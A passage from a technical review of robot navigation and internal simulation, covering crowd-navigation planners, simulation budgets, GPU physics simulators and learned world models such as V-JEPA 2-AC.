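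In the robot version, one Nao watched another walk to a goal and then went there itself. The watching robot first planned its own route from the demonstrator's starting point to its end point, taking account of any obstacles in the demonstrator's way. It then compared the costs of the two routes:

ΔE = |E(observed) − E(planned)| × S.

The researchers used path length as the cost E. They kept S, which measures how much a part of the demonstration stands out, at 1. If ΔE was below a threshold, the robot concluded that reaching the end point explained the whole walk. Otherwise it added the midpoint of the observed path as a subgoal, planned again and repeated the comparison, adding more points until ΔE fell below the threshold. For example, if the demonstrator walked 3 m when the robot's plan needed only 2 m, the extra metre would suggest a deliberate detour.

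The three main conditions produced these results:

| What the demonstrator did | What the imitator concluded | What the imitator did |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to the goal | Only the end point mattered | Walked straight there |
| Took a detour with nothing in the way | The detour was a subgoal | Went through an intermediate point |
| Took a detour round obstacles | The obstacles explained the detour | Walked straight there |

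In a fourth condition, used as a control, the obstacles were present, but the researchers programmed the detour directly instead of letting the demonstrator's route planner choose it. The imitator again ignored the detour, which confirmed that how the demonstrator's route was produced didn't affect the result. The control also showed that the imitator compares routes and has no access to intentions, so it can't tell a detour someone wanted from one the obstacles required.

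The robot would also miss a person's deliberate choice between two routes of equal length on opposite sides of a table, because the comparison uses only their cost, which is the same. The method needs the end point of the walk, but a robot avoiding a collision has to guess it while the person is still moving.

Comparing its planned route with one it observes can also let a robot learn that its own plan is poor. In a second experiment, the researchers removed part of the arena from the imitator's route planner, so it took an unnecessary detour. When it saw the demonstrator walk straight to the goal, the cost difference was again large, this time because the observed route was shorter. The imitator added points from that route until it could use the shortcut.

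### The freezing robot problem

In the corridor example from the previous section, a second person on the right would have made all four of the robot's actions look dangerous. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. When a crowd is complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. A usable path usually exists, because people would make room for the robot.

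Uncertainty about where people will move is an obvious possible reason for a robot to find no clear path. Suppose a person takes up 0.5 m of a corridor 2.4 m wide, and the prediction allows for 0.2 m of sideways drift in each direction every second. After 5 seconds, the area where the person might be is 2.5 m wide and fills the corridor. Researchers had therefore tried to make individual predictions more precise or limit how far the uncertainty could grow.

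Trautman and Krause argued that this missed the main cause. If three people are walking side by side towards the robot, a perfect forecast of their present courses still shows no gap. A gap opens only when they react to the robot, and a planner that predicts people's movements independently of the robot leaves out that reaction. An ordinary consequence engine simulates everyone together, but it can have the same problem if its simulated people don't make way for the robot.

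Their remedy was to predict everyone's movements jointly, with the robot as one member of the crowd. In the version that Trautman and colleagues tested, the probability of a joint future is

p(f_R, f₁, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) · ψ · p(f_R | z) · p(f₁ | z) · … · p(f_n | z).

Here f_R is the robot's path, f₁ to f_n are the people's paths, z stands for the observations so far, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The separate p terms describe where each agent would go if it were alone. The factor ψ connects them. For every pair of agents at every time step, it multiplies the total by

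1 − α · exp(−d / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two agents, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With α at 0, the agents ignore one another. With α at 0.99, a future in which two agents occupy the same spot loses 99 per cent of its weight at that time step. A future in which the person moves slightly left and the robot slightly right keeps nearly all of it. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable joint future, then observes the crowd again.

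Trautman and colleagues tested this over 488 runs in the cafeteria, where the robot had to cross 6 m of floor at lunchtime. They counted a run as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot because it was within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. A planner that predicted each person's movements in detail, but planned as if nobody would react to the robot, was unsafe in 63 per cent of 126 runs and often crept along the walls. Joint prediction was unsafe in 28 per cent of 89 runs, and in 19 per cent of 108 runs when it also used the hot spots. A simple planner that slowed or stopped for people was always safe, but it couldn't get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

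The operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and probably influenced the crowd. In crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, customers hardly noticed the original robot, so it couldn't count on them to make way. The researchers therefore gave it a torso-like shape, a head and a sun hat.

In *Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium for crowd navigation*, Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024) trace both the dance and the freezing problem to planners that leave out people's reactions. They treat crowd navigation as a game in which each agent wants to keep to its own route and avoid collisions. Their method finds a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Each strategy assigns probabilities to a range of paths, so the robot doesn't depend on a person stepping aside in exactly the predicted way. They demonstrated the method on a four-legged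 robot that moved among people and did all its sensing and computing on board.

### Trials among real people

Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, deployed joint prediction on a university campus in Munich. Their planner chooses the robot's path and predicts people's responses in a single calculation. It assumes that each person picks the collision-free velocity closest to the intended one. To run fast enough, it models only the two people likely to reach the robot soonest and treats everyone else as stationary. It looks 2 seconds ahead and replans ten times a second.

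The robot travelled 6.73 km in 1 hour 51 minutes, and its operators took control 49 times, or about once every 2.3 minutes. More than half of these takeovers happened on pavements. The researchers believe this was because the robot couldn't detect downward steps and sometimes tried to drive off the kerb. Indoors, the operators took control only twice in nearly 18 minutes. The robot detected about three people at a time on average, far fewer than in a dense crowd, and the researchers had not yet compared its planner with others. The trial shows that joint prediction can run on a mobile robot outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show how much joint prediction improves safety there.

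The study by Stratton and colleagues did compare different models of people, and its results are less favourable. Pairs of volunteers built block towers at small tables while a robot moved between the tables. The robot used the same sampling-based planner in all five trials, but with a different model of people in each. In one trial, it didn't detect people at all.

Lower prediction error went with lower team productivity, and the robot that ignored people outperformed both CoHAN and the learned model on this measure. People also moved most smoothly around it, and some said it seemed more predictable. However, people felt more discomfort with it than with the learned model. Its top speed of 0.3 m per second probably made it easy to walk around. The researchers measured productivity, smoothness, workload and comfort, so the results don't show that a robot can safely ignore people.

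Average error is also a poor guide to how a prediction will affect the robot's actions. Two predictions can both be wrong by a metre, but if one underestimates a person's speed, the robot may calculate that it has time to cross in front of them and then block their way.

The study also tested joint prediction's assumption that people will cooperate. The researchers scored how much each side's movements helped to avoid a future collision. A positive score means moving out of the way, and a negative one means moving towards a more direct collision. In Toulouse the robot scored 0.183 and people scored 0.024. In Michigan the robot scored 0.032 and people scored −0.041, so on average people there didn't cooperate. The Michigan robot weighed 24.5 kg and the Toulouse robot 227 kg. Stratton and colleagues suspect that people found the smaller robot easier to ignore, but they couldn't separate the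 effect of size from other differences between the sites.

This is consistent with the cafeteria results, because strangers crossing a lunchtime crowd behave differently from people busy with a task at a table. Engineers therefore can't assume that people will cooperate with a robot. *HiCrowd* (2026) reports simulations in which planners trained by trial and error had more collisions when pedestrians replayed their recorded paths and so couldn't react to the robot. A robot may drive into someone it wrongly expects to make way, but it may never get through a crowd if it doesn't expect anyone to move.

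Stopping is not always safe. In *TASC* (2026), a simulated robot among ten pedestrians collided with one in 17.4 per cent of runs. In 94 per cent of these collisions, the robot was in the pedestrian's field of view. When the researchers made the robot stop whenever a collision was less than 2 seconds away, the rate rose to 30.9 per cent because pedestrians walked into it. The figures depend on how reluctant the simulated pedestrians were to give way, but they show that a robot needs to predict how people will respond even when it stays still.

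In recent designs, the robot tries to learn as it moves how far it can rely on people to cooperate, or on its own predictions. The planner in *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) infers how cooperative each pedestrian is and adjusts how far ahead it plans. In *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation* (Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues, 2026), the robot estimates its prediction errors and adjusts its safety margins to match. The method doesn't require knowing why the predictions were wrong. In 300 paired simulations with a moving obstacle, it cut the share of runs with physical contact from 10 per cent to 1.33 per cent and added 0.68 seconds to the average journey.

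### Whether this amounts to a theory of mind

Winfield argues that his experiments demonstrate several components of an artificial theory of mind. He designed them to study safety, ethics and imitation, and recognised this only afterwards. The claim depends heavily on his working definition of theory of mind as the ability to explain and predict the actions of oneself and others. His robots do predict actions, in small arenas with few agents. Explanation is mainly a proposal, in which a care robot would answer "what would you do if I fell down?" by simulating the fall and describing its response.

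Winfield acknowledges that the robots don't know about minds, and arguably don't know about anything. They have no emotions and no model of anyone else's. None of them would pass the tests that the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff used in 1978 to argue that chimpanzees have a theory of mind. But Winfield maintains that the robots have simple machine versions of beliefs, desires and intentions, such as a record that the path on the left is safe.

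His most doubtful example is the pedestrian experiment, which he says arguably demonstrates false beliefs. Each robot did make a false prediction about the other. But psychologists' false-belief tests check whether a child understands that someone else is mistaken. Neither robot represented what the other expected, so neither could have recognised the other's mistake.

A variant of the rescue experiment comes closer, because the robot keeps a record of whether another agent knows about a hazard and acts on that record. The robot calls out "danger!" to a proxy human, and if it hears "ok, understood", it changes its label for the proxy human from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and doesn't intervene. But its programmers wrote both labels and the phrase that switches between them, and the robot can't tell whether someone who says "ok, understood" has really understood.

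## Fitting the simulation into the time available

Simulations take time, and everyone around the robot keeps moving while it runs them. If a robot chooses a new action every half second, it has half a second to simulate all its options. This limits how many actions it can test and how far ahead it can look.

### The simulation budget

The simulation budget equals the simulator's speed-up s, meaning how many times faster than real time it runs, multiplied by the cycle time c between two decisions. Dividing the budget by the horizon h gives the number of rollouts the robot can afford:

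N = (s × c) / h.

Winfield and colleagues calculated how much simulation they could fit into each cycle of the consequence engine for the 2014 rescue experiment. Stage ran about 600 times faster than real time, and the engine started a new cycle every 0.5 seconds, so it could simulate 300 seconds per cycle. This allowed 30 rollouts of 10 seconds, one for each destination in the 6 by 5 grid. They ignored the time needed to evaluate and score the results because it was negligible.

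Looking further ahead or deciding more often leaves fewer rollouts, unless the engineer adds computers:

| Setting | Simulated time per cycle | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s horizon, 0.5 s cycle | 300 s | 30 |
| 15 s horizon, 0.5 s cycle | 300 s | 20 |
| 10 s horizon, 0.2 s cycle | 120 s | 12 |
| 10 s horizon, 0.5 s cycle, two simulators | 600 s | 60 |

Stage's running time also grows roughly in proportion to the number of robots, so doubling the number of robots would about halve the number of rollouts. Blum and colleagues expected a smaller effect, with many more robots adding little computation because Stage scales well.

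The robot with the engine had a top speed of 0.1 m per second, so it could travel up to 1 m in 10 seconds. The slower proxy humans covered 0.7 m in that time, and *From robot swarms to ethical robots* (Winfield, 2015) repeats this figure. Both e-puck papers also list a top speed of 1 m per second among their robot commands, which contradicts these distances. The lower speed must be right, because the robot without the engine in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* covered 1.93 m of corridor in an average of 19.6 seconds, or about 0.1 m per second.

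### How far everyone moves between decisions

At 0.1 m per second, an e-puck travels 5 cm in the half second between decisions, well within the 22 cm that Blum and colleagues required between robots. A robot moving at walking pace, about 1.4 m per second, travels 70 cm in that time.

The robot can take almost two half-second cycles to respond to a change. The engine copies everyone's position at the start of each cycle and delivers its scores at the end. If a person turns just after the copy, the turn enters the simulation half a second later, and the new scores arrive half a second after that. In one second, a person and a robot approaching each other at walking pace close a gap of 2.8 m.

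Old position data add a smaller delay. In the corridor experiment, the cameras located the robots 50 times a second, but the system broadcast their positions only 15 times a second, so the data could be about 67 milliseconds old. That rate was fast enough for the e-pucks, whose control loop ran ten times a second.

A robot moving at walking pace would have to make 28 decisions a second to travel only 5 cm between decisions. Stage could then simulate about 21 seconds per cycle, enough for two 10-second rollouts. A robot this fast needs a much faster simulator or a larger safety distance. It also needs a reflex like the e-pucks' infrared avoidance, which doesn't wait for the engine.

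### When the robot can change its mind

The robot can simulate 30 actions in the half second available only if each simulation follows a single action for the full 10 seconds. If the robot can switch to any of the 30 actions at two points during the 10 seconds, there are 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 possible sequences. Simulating all of them in full takes 270,000 simulated seconds, or 450 seconds of computing at Stage's speed.

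A programmer can save some of this work by simulating shared beginnings only once. If the robot can switch a third and two thirds of the way through, there are 30 first parts, 900 second parts and 27,000 third parts, each lasting 3.3 seconds. Together they take about 155 seconds of computing, still 310 times the time available. Sharing doesn't save more because nearly all the work is in the third parts.

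Blum and colleagues describe two extreme ways to prune the tree. A robot can try every action but look only one step ahead, or follow each action to the horizon without considering switches to other actions. They chose the second as one of the simplest forms of pruning. They concede that their design won't scale well to robots with more complex behaviour until someone solves the problem of the growing tree.

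### Saving rollouts

Blum and colleagues used two rules of thumb to save simulation time. They defined an attention area around the robot, and the engine skips any action that would end outside it and leaves distant robots out of the simulation. The area extends less far behind the robot than in front because the robot is usually moving away from whatever is behind it. The researchers compare this shape to the attention of prey animals. They chose the area's size by trial and error in simulation and didn't try to optimise it, since the robot already performed well enough.

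The corridor grid had 18 destinations. With the attention area, the engine ran an average of 9.1 rollouts per step on the real robots and 8.6 in simulation. Even if every rollout had lasted 15 seconds, 9.1 of them would have used only 137 of the 300 seconds available.

A small attention area will sometimes exclude a robot that matters, or one that makes a third robot turn into the simulating robot's path. In 10 seconds, the simulating robot can travel 1 m and another robot can travel up to 0.8 m towards it, so two robots just over 2 m apart could come within 22 cm of each other. The area would have to cover almost the whole 2.2 m corridor to include every possible encounter. The engine normally has time to respond once an excluded robot enters the area, but an area sized for pedestrians might be too small for a cyclist.

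The other rule adapts each action's horizon separately, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If a rollout is safe, the engine makes the next one for that action 50 per cent longer. If it is dangerous, the engine cuts the horizon by 20 per cent and immediately simulates the action again. The horizon of an action that stays safe therefore grows from 7.5 to 11.25 seconds, then to the 15-second maximum, in two cycles. Blum and colleagues made the cuts smaller than the increases to balance saving computing time, reacting quickly to danger and looking far enough ahead.

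A collision 11 seconds ahead, for example, appears in runs of 15 and 12 seconds but not in a run of 9.6 seconds. The published description doesn't specify whether the engine keeps shortening the horizon within one cycle. If it does so until the action passes or the horizon reaches 7.5 seconds, the final result is always the same as with a fixed horizon of 7.5 seconds, because any danger within 7.5 seconds appears in every run and any later danger eventually drops out. The longer runs can affect the robot's choice only if the engine stops shortening the horizon sooner.

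### How quickly predictions go wrong

A faster simulator would allow longer rollouts, but they would also be less accurate. In Blum and colleagues' 489-second recording of six robots, the median error relative to the distance travelled grew linearly with the horizon. Since the distance also grows with the horizon, doubling the horizon roughly quadrupled the accumulated error. The relative error was also high at very short horizons, but only because the robots had travelled almost no distance.

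The researchers blamed most of the growth in error on a 3-degree misalignment of the tracking system, which came from a ground plate that its operators had placed by hand. On open floor, such a rotation does not affect the prediction error, because a robot's starting position, predicted path and recorded path all rotate together, but it does put the walls in the wrong place. If the rotation was around the centre of a 2.2 m arena, the simulated and real walls would be about 6 cm apart at the ends. A simulated robot would then turn away from the wall too early or too late and continue in the wrong direction. Longer rollouts contain more of these turns, which would explain why the error grew with the horizon.

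The engine limits the effect of prediction errors by discarding its results and restarting from fresh positions twice a second. It simulates an encounter 10 seconds away about 20 times before it happens, and the prediction generally improves as the robots get closer. The prediction needs to be accurate by the time the robot has just enough time left to act. An e-puck needs 2.2 seconds to move 22 cm aside, so a poor prediction at 10 seconds is acceptable if the prediction at 3 seconds is good.

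Fresh data can't correct an error that the simulator repeats every time. If a wall is 6 cm out of place in the map, it is out of place in all 20 simulations. A wrong assumption that a person will step aside is also repeated in all 20.

### Why looking further can paralyse the robot

Even with a perfect simulator, a horizon can be too long, because the further ahead a robot looks, the more likely it is to find danger on every path. Suppose that each action has a 5 per cent chance per second of bringing another robot too close. The robot taking that action then has a 60 per cent chance of staying safe for 10 seconds, but only a 5 per cent chance of staying safe for a minute. If the corridor robot's 18 actions were independent, it would find no safe action in 43 per cent of decisions with a one-minute horizon, and in 96 per cent with a two-minute horizon.

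These rollouts greatly overstate the danger because each one assumes that the robot keeps to a single action for the whole minute. The real robot would have 120 chances to turn aside in that time. The assumption becomes less realistic as the horizon gets longer.

Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the penalty for dangers that lie further in the future. In the earlier invented example, a dangerous action lost 1,000 points, and the safe ones differed by a few points in task value. If the penalty shrank by a fifth for every second of delay, it would be 640 points for a collision 2 seconds away, 107 for one 10 seconds away, and about 1 for one 30 seconds away. The robot would avoid the nearest danger and almost ignore the furthest. The researchers didn't need this in their experiments because the laptop limited them to horizons of around 10 seconds. A fixed limit is cruder because it counts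 a collision just inside it in full and ignores one just outside it.

They cite a similar result from Johansson and Balkenius, who in 2008 simulated four robot thieves stealing gold from a house guarded by one robot. The thieves predicted the guard's movements so they could take the gold unseen. They did best when they predicted about as far ahead as the time they needed to complete their task, and predicting further ahead didn't always help.

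Johansson (2009), in *Anticipation and Attention in Robot Control*, concluded that the best prediction time depends on the task and the situation, and that a system that doesn't adjust for this can perform worse even when it predicts further ahead. This supports giving each action its own prediction horizon. A robot crossing a doorway needs to predict whether the doorway will stay clear for the 3 seconds it takes to get through, and a 15-second rollout mostly adds irrelevant dangers on the other side.

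### What faster simulators have changed

Stage reached 600 times real time on an ordinary laptop processor, but it simulated only wheeled robots on a flat floor. Engineers have since adapted full physics engines to graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of similar calculations at once. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *LocoMuJoCo*, timed the physics engine MuJoCo on a model of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They used a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card, and each step covered 0.02 seconds of simulated time. Converted to a half-second cycle, their measurements look like this:

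| Hardware | Rollouts at once | Combined speed-up | Reach of each rollout in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor, one program | 1 | 23 | 11 s |
| Processor, eight programs | 8 | 166 | 10 s |
| GPU | 1 | 8 | 4 s |
| GPU | 1,024 | 3,700 | 1.8 s |
| GPU | 8,192 | 7,550 | 0.5 s |

At a speed-up of 3,700, the budget formula gives 185 rollouts of 10 seconds. In fact the GPU would complete none of them in time, because it advances 1,024 rollouts together and each gets only 1.8 seconds ahead. The formula works when a computer runs rollouts one after another and can exchange their number for their length. With parallel rollouts, the horizon also has to satisfy

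h ≤ c × s₁,

where s₁ is the speed-up of a single rollout while all the others are running.

As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* explains, simulating K candidate actions of N steps each requires K × N steps in total. A computer can simulate the candidates at the same time because they don't depend on one another, but it normally has to compute each candidate's steps in order because each step depends on the one before. A GPU simulates a single candidate more slowly than an ordinary processor does because it spends so much time on the fixed delays of each step.

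The processor's speed-up of 23 is far below the 4,000 that Howell and colleagues reported for a humanoid in 2022. The two tests used different models and settings, and Al-Hafez and colleagues also included the calculation of sensor readings and rewards in their timing of each step. Collision checking can also greatly affect speed. At every step, an older GPU version of MuJoCo checked all 502 pairs of body parts that might touch. A newer version first discards pairs that are far apart, and it ran the same humanoid 17 to 50 times faster. When the researchers kept only the contacts between feet and floor, the older version ran 5 to 9 times faster than before, while the newer one's speed hardly changed.

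For these reasons, an engineer can't take a speed-up from a published headline figure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, contrasts two GPU simulators. Isaac Gym's developers reported 150,000 steps a second for a robot hand on one GPU. Isaac Lab's figure is over 900,000 frames a second, but it comes from eight GPUs and includes the time spent on learning. The Isaac Lab paper also omits the length of a physics step for every task, so readers can't convert steps per second into simulated seconds.

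*Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a real robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block to a target. The planner compared 1,024 rollouts in each round and replanned 8 to 10 times a second on one graphics card. In simulated tests, each rollout covered only 0.375 or 0.625 seconds.

The group's later system, which balanced a ball on a plate, is much faster. Dierking and colleagues compared it with Hydrax, the software underlying the earlier system, at identical settings. The later system computed 256 rollouts in 34 milliseconds, while Hydrax took 164 milliseconds. At 3,010 rollouts, the later system was almost 19 times as fast. It could compute about 14,000 rollouts ten times a second for pushing, or 3,600 rollouts twenty times a second for balancing. The researchers measured these upper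 limits in simulation, without the extra work that a real robot requires.

Shorter calculations can be enough for walking robots. Schramm and colleagues describe an earlier planner for a four-legged robot that computed 10,000 rollouts of 12 steps each in under 20 milliseconds on a GPU. Another planner updates its plan 100 times a second on an ordinary processor.

GPUs have therefore largely removed the limit on how many separate actions a robot can test, and they have made full physics practical while the robot is moving. They haven't extended how far ahead the robot can simulate as much. Half a second is enough for pushing a block, but a pedestrian covers only 70 cm in that time. For a robot that has to pass people in a corridor, the eight ordinary programs in the table would be more useful than the GPU because they can simulate eight actions 10 seconds ahead. A flat-floor simulator like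 Stage would be better still.

### Contact, delay and the growing tree

Contact between objects remains hard to simulate quickly. In the block-pushing experiment, the simulation became unstable with time steps longer than 0.025 seconds. Objects sank deep into each other within one step, and the simulator then pushed them apart with accelerations that had little to do with real friction. Shorter steps prevent this, but the robot has to compute more of them to look equally far ahead. The researchers had to balance accurate contact against a longer horizon, which they see as a basic conflict for robots that have to replan in real time.

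In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared seven GPU simulators with a real collision. They rolled a steel ball down a slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 cm wide, and recorded where the cubes lay after 5 seconds. They repeated this 16 times and gave the simulators the measured sizes, weights and friction. For six simulators, the average distance between matched simulated and real cubes was 2.5 to 5.4 cm, or roughly one to three cube widths. The seventh, Madrona, was off by more than 2 m because its cubes hardly slowed on the floor.

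Speed did not predict accuracy. The most accurate simulator, ManiSkill, ran about 75 times slower than the fastest, Genesis, in a separate test with a robot arm. Genesis ran about 500 times slower when the task changed from moving the arm to dropping a stack of cubes. A speed-up measured on a robot moving freely is therefore a poor guide to the speed-up for one that has to handle a pile of objects.

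Four of the seven simulators also gave different results for identical copies of the same scene within a single run. In three of them, the cubes ended up 4 to 5 cm apart on average. Zhang and colleagues explain that a GPU can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and that collisions then magnify the differences. A robot comparing actions could therefore give two identical candidates different scores. Averaging several runs of each action reduces the effect, but every extra run takes up some of the available time.

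Simulating more versions of the scene doesn't necessarily reveal which one is right. In the block-pushing study, Dierking and colleagues ran eight versions with different weights and friction, and gave more influence to those whose predictions matched the real block. Light or slippery simulated blocks overshot and produced large errors. Heavy ones barely moved, so those versions could look accurate by accident, and the planner gradually gave them more influence. Varying the distance at which the simulator registers a contact gave a clearer signal. On the real arm, using several such versions improved the block's final position, though the researchers couldn't show conclusively that adjusting each version's influence was better than weighting them all equally.

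Delay is easier to compensate for, at least partly. The arm's planner replans about ten times a second, but a separate controller picks the current command from the latest plan 50 times a second, so the arm moves smoothly between plans. In their later system, Dierking and colleagues also measure how long planning and execution take, and simulate the scene forward by that long before testing any actions. The plan then begins from where things should be when the arm starts executing it. A consequence engine could do the same by starting each rollout half a second in the future.

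This correction is only as accurate as the prediction it uses. It works for a block that keeps sliding, but if a person turned 50 milliseconds ago and the robot's data are 100 milliseconds old, the simulator will still move the person straight ahead. A robot also needs a safe way to respond when its data stop arriving. The controller that Al-Hafez and colleagues provide for a different humanoid, the AgiBot X2 Ultra, damps the robot's movements if its sensor data are out of date.

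Gains in simulation speed have not kept up with the number of possible action sequences. To simulate all 27,000 sequences from the earlier example within half a second, a computer would have to run 540,000 times faster than real time. Genesis simulated the robot arm at a combined speed of about 111,000 times real time, using 131,072 parallel copies that each ran slightly slower than real time. That is 185 times faster than Stage, but each additional change of action multiplies the number of sequences by 30, so the gain is enough for only about one and a half more changes.

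Blum and colleagues suggested replacing the fixed list of actions with random sampling, and the planners in these newer systems work this way. They never search the whole tree, so their success depends on which branches they sample. Dierking and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated point that had to leave a U-shaped trap to reach its goal. With 128 rollouts per round, two standard methods, MPPI and the cross-entropy method, never escaped in six attempts. The cross-entropy method kept repeating the same movements near the inner wall without touching it. MPPI's averaging drove the point towards the centre of the trap, where the penalty for hitting the walls balanced the pull towards the goal. Predictive sampling escaped once. A method that mixed small variations on the current plan with commands from the whole range escaped all six times with the same number of rollouts.

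## Using a learned model instead of a programmed simulator

A programmed simulator contains only what engineers put into it. Researchers could measure the 27 wooden cubes before simulating them, but nobody measures the contents of a kitchen cupboard. Some things are hard to simulate even after they have been measured, such as a bag of crisps that folds differently each time a gripper closes on it. The robot's body can also change, and if a leg breaks, every rollout that assumes four working legs will be wrong. In these cases, a robot can use a model learned from recordings of what happened when it, or another robot, moved.

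### Robots that learned their own bodies

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, but its program didn't specify how its parts fitted together. The robot began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. It created 15 candidate models, each a simulation of a differently built robot, and adjusted them to match the recording. Next, it searched for a movement that would make the 15 simulated robots tilt as differently as possible, because the real result would best distinguish the models. It made that movement, corrected the models and repeated the cycle. After 16 cycles, it ran simulations with the most accurate model to find a way to walk.

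The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot restarted the cycle from its best model, adjusted the lengths of the simulated limbs and found a new gait that kept it moving forward. The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long, and the robot's estimate was wrong by 2.2 cm on average, compared with about 5 cm when it chose its test movements at random. The method was less reliable at finding the body's original layout. It found the correct arrangement of parts in 13 of 30 experiments, compared with 7 or 8 for random movements.

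The robot needed only 16 physical movements because it ran more than 250,000 internal simulations. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover couldn't make hundreds of thousands of trial movements to recover from an accident, because "it may damage itself further or fall off a cliff". Each of his robot's models was an explicit simulation, so a person could inspect it to see whether a leg was missing. The researchers pointed out that a neural network would be harder to check.

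Later robots learned their shape from cameras. According to *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025), researchers in 2022 used depth images to model the whole body of a robot with four joints, and others extended the method to robots with more joints and then to separate models of each part. These models depend on clear images. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found that blur and image noise made a robot worse at predicting its own shape, planning and recovering from damage. Cleaning up the images and separating the robot from its background restored nearly all of the lost performance.

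A walking robot can also diagnose itself without a camera. In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025), the robot keeps using its normal gait after an accident and records its motion with an onboard sensor. It models probable kinds of damage to identify which limbs it has lost. It avoids random test movements, which could damage it further.

The alternative is to adapt the controller directly, without first working out what has changed. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), this often works only if the damaged robot still behaves much like the simulation made before the damage. A robot that learns a new self-model can cope with much larger changes.

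### How a learned world model chooses an action

A learned world model, unlike a self-model, predicts how the whole scene will change, usually from camera images. Generating every pixel of a future image takes a lot of computing, much of it used on irrelevant details such as the texture of a tablecloth. Many recent systems therefore predict a latent state, a long list of numbers that a neural network has learned to extract from the image.

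*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes one such system, built at Meta. The researchers first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by having it predict missing parts of the videos. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, the predictor, on less than 62 hours of video of a Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, under remote control. The recordings included failures as well as successes, with no labels to tell them apart. From each image, the position of the gripper and its next movement, the predictor learned to estimate the next encoded image. The complete system, V-JEPA 2-AC, chooses an action as follows:

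1. It encodes the current camera image as z and a photograph of the goal as z_g.
2. It samples 800 possible movements of the gripper.
3. For each movement a, it predicts the encoded image that would follow.
4. It scores each prediction by its distance from the goal, E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁, where P is the predictor and s is the gripper's current state. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers.
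5. It narrows the search over ten rounds with the cross-entropy method.
6. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new image and the cycle starts again.

To plan several steps ahead, the system feeds each predicted state back into the predictor along with the next movement.

This is much the same loop as the consequence engine's, but the score measures only how closely the predicted future resembles a photograph. Each encoded image is about 360,000 numbers, and none is labelled as the distance to the nearest person. To check for danger, an engineer has to train another network to recognise it in those numbers.

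The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a neural network policy that turns images directly into movements without predicting their results.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
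| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

For the pick-and-place tasks, the system received three photographs instead of one. They showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, and finally in place. The system switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of steps.

Each movement took 16 seconds to plan on one consumer graphics card, so the 18 steps of a pick-and-place task needed almost five minutes of planning. The researchers also tested Cosmos, a video-generating model, which took four minutes per movement with a tenth as many candidates and never completed a pick-and-place task. Meta's researchers later cut V-JEPA 2-AC's planning time to 3 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. That is still slow for a robot among people, because a pedestrian walks about 4 m in 3 seconds and about 22 m in 16 seconds, and each prediction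 covered only one movement of the gripper. The method therefore suits a table where nothing moves unless the robot moves it.

### Planning further ahead in less time

In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), V-JEPA 2-AC received only the final photograph, without the two intermediate ones, and succeeded in none of 50 pick-and-place trials with each object. To fetch the object, the gripper first has to move in a way that makes the scene look less like the goal, and the search rejects such movements because they score worse.

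The researchers solved this with two models of the same scene. A third network compresses a series of movements into four numbers, and the high-level model, trained on segments of up to four seconds, predicts the result of the series. The robot uses this model to plan a rough route to the goal, and the first predicted state on that route replaces the missing photograph. The robot then uses the low-level model to search for individual movements that lead to that state. It plans again with both models after each step. Trained on about 130 hours of robot recordings, the system placed the cup in 70 per cent of trials and the box in 60 per cent. It opened or closed drawers in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent for the low-level model alone. Many failures came from misjudged depth or movements that narrowly missed.

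*Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes planning faster by predicting the final state directly from a complete sequence of movements, instead of predicting each step in turn. If a planner compares N sequences of H steps in each of I rounds, a step-by-step model makes (NI + 1) × H predictions. Fast-JEPA makes about NI + H, plus H calls to a network that proposes the initial plan. With 100 sequences, 10 rounds and 5 steps, that means 1,005 predictions instead of 5,005.

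Fast-JEPA took 11 milliseconds on average to plan and succeeded in 96.5 per cent of trials across four simulated tasks, including pushing a block and moving between two rooms. An earlier model of the same kind, LeWM, took 730 milliseconds and succeeded in 82.4 per cent. When the goal moved or the surroundings changed during the task, Fast-JEPA's success rate fell to 73.8 per cent. Its planning time would be short enough for a robot among people, but the researchers tested it only in simulation. The method also saves time by skipping what happens along the way, but the path matters as much as the end point for a safety check, because a gripper can reach the right place after passing through the space where someone's hand was.

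### Choosing among the actions a policy proposes

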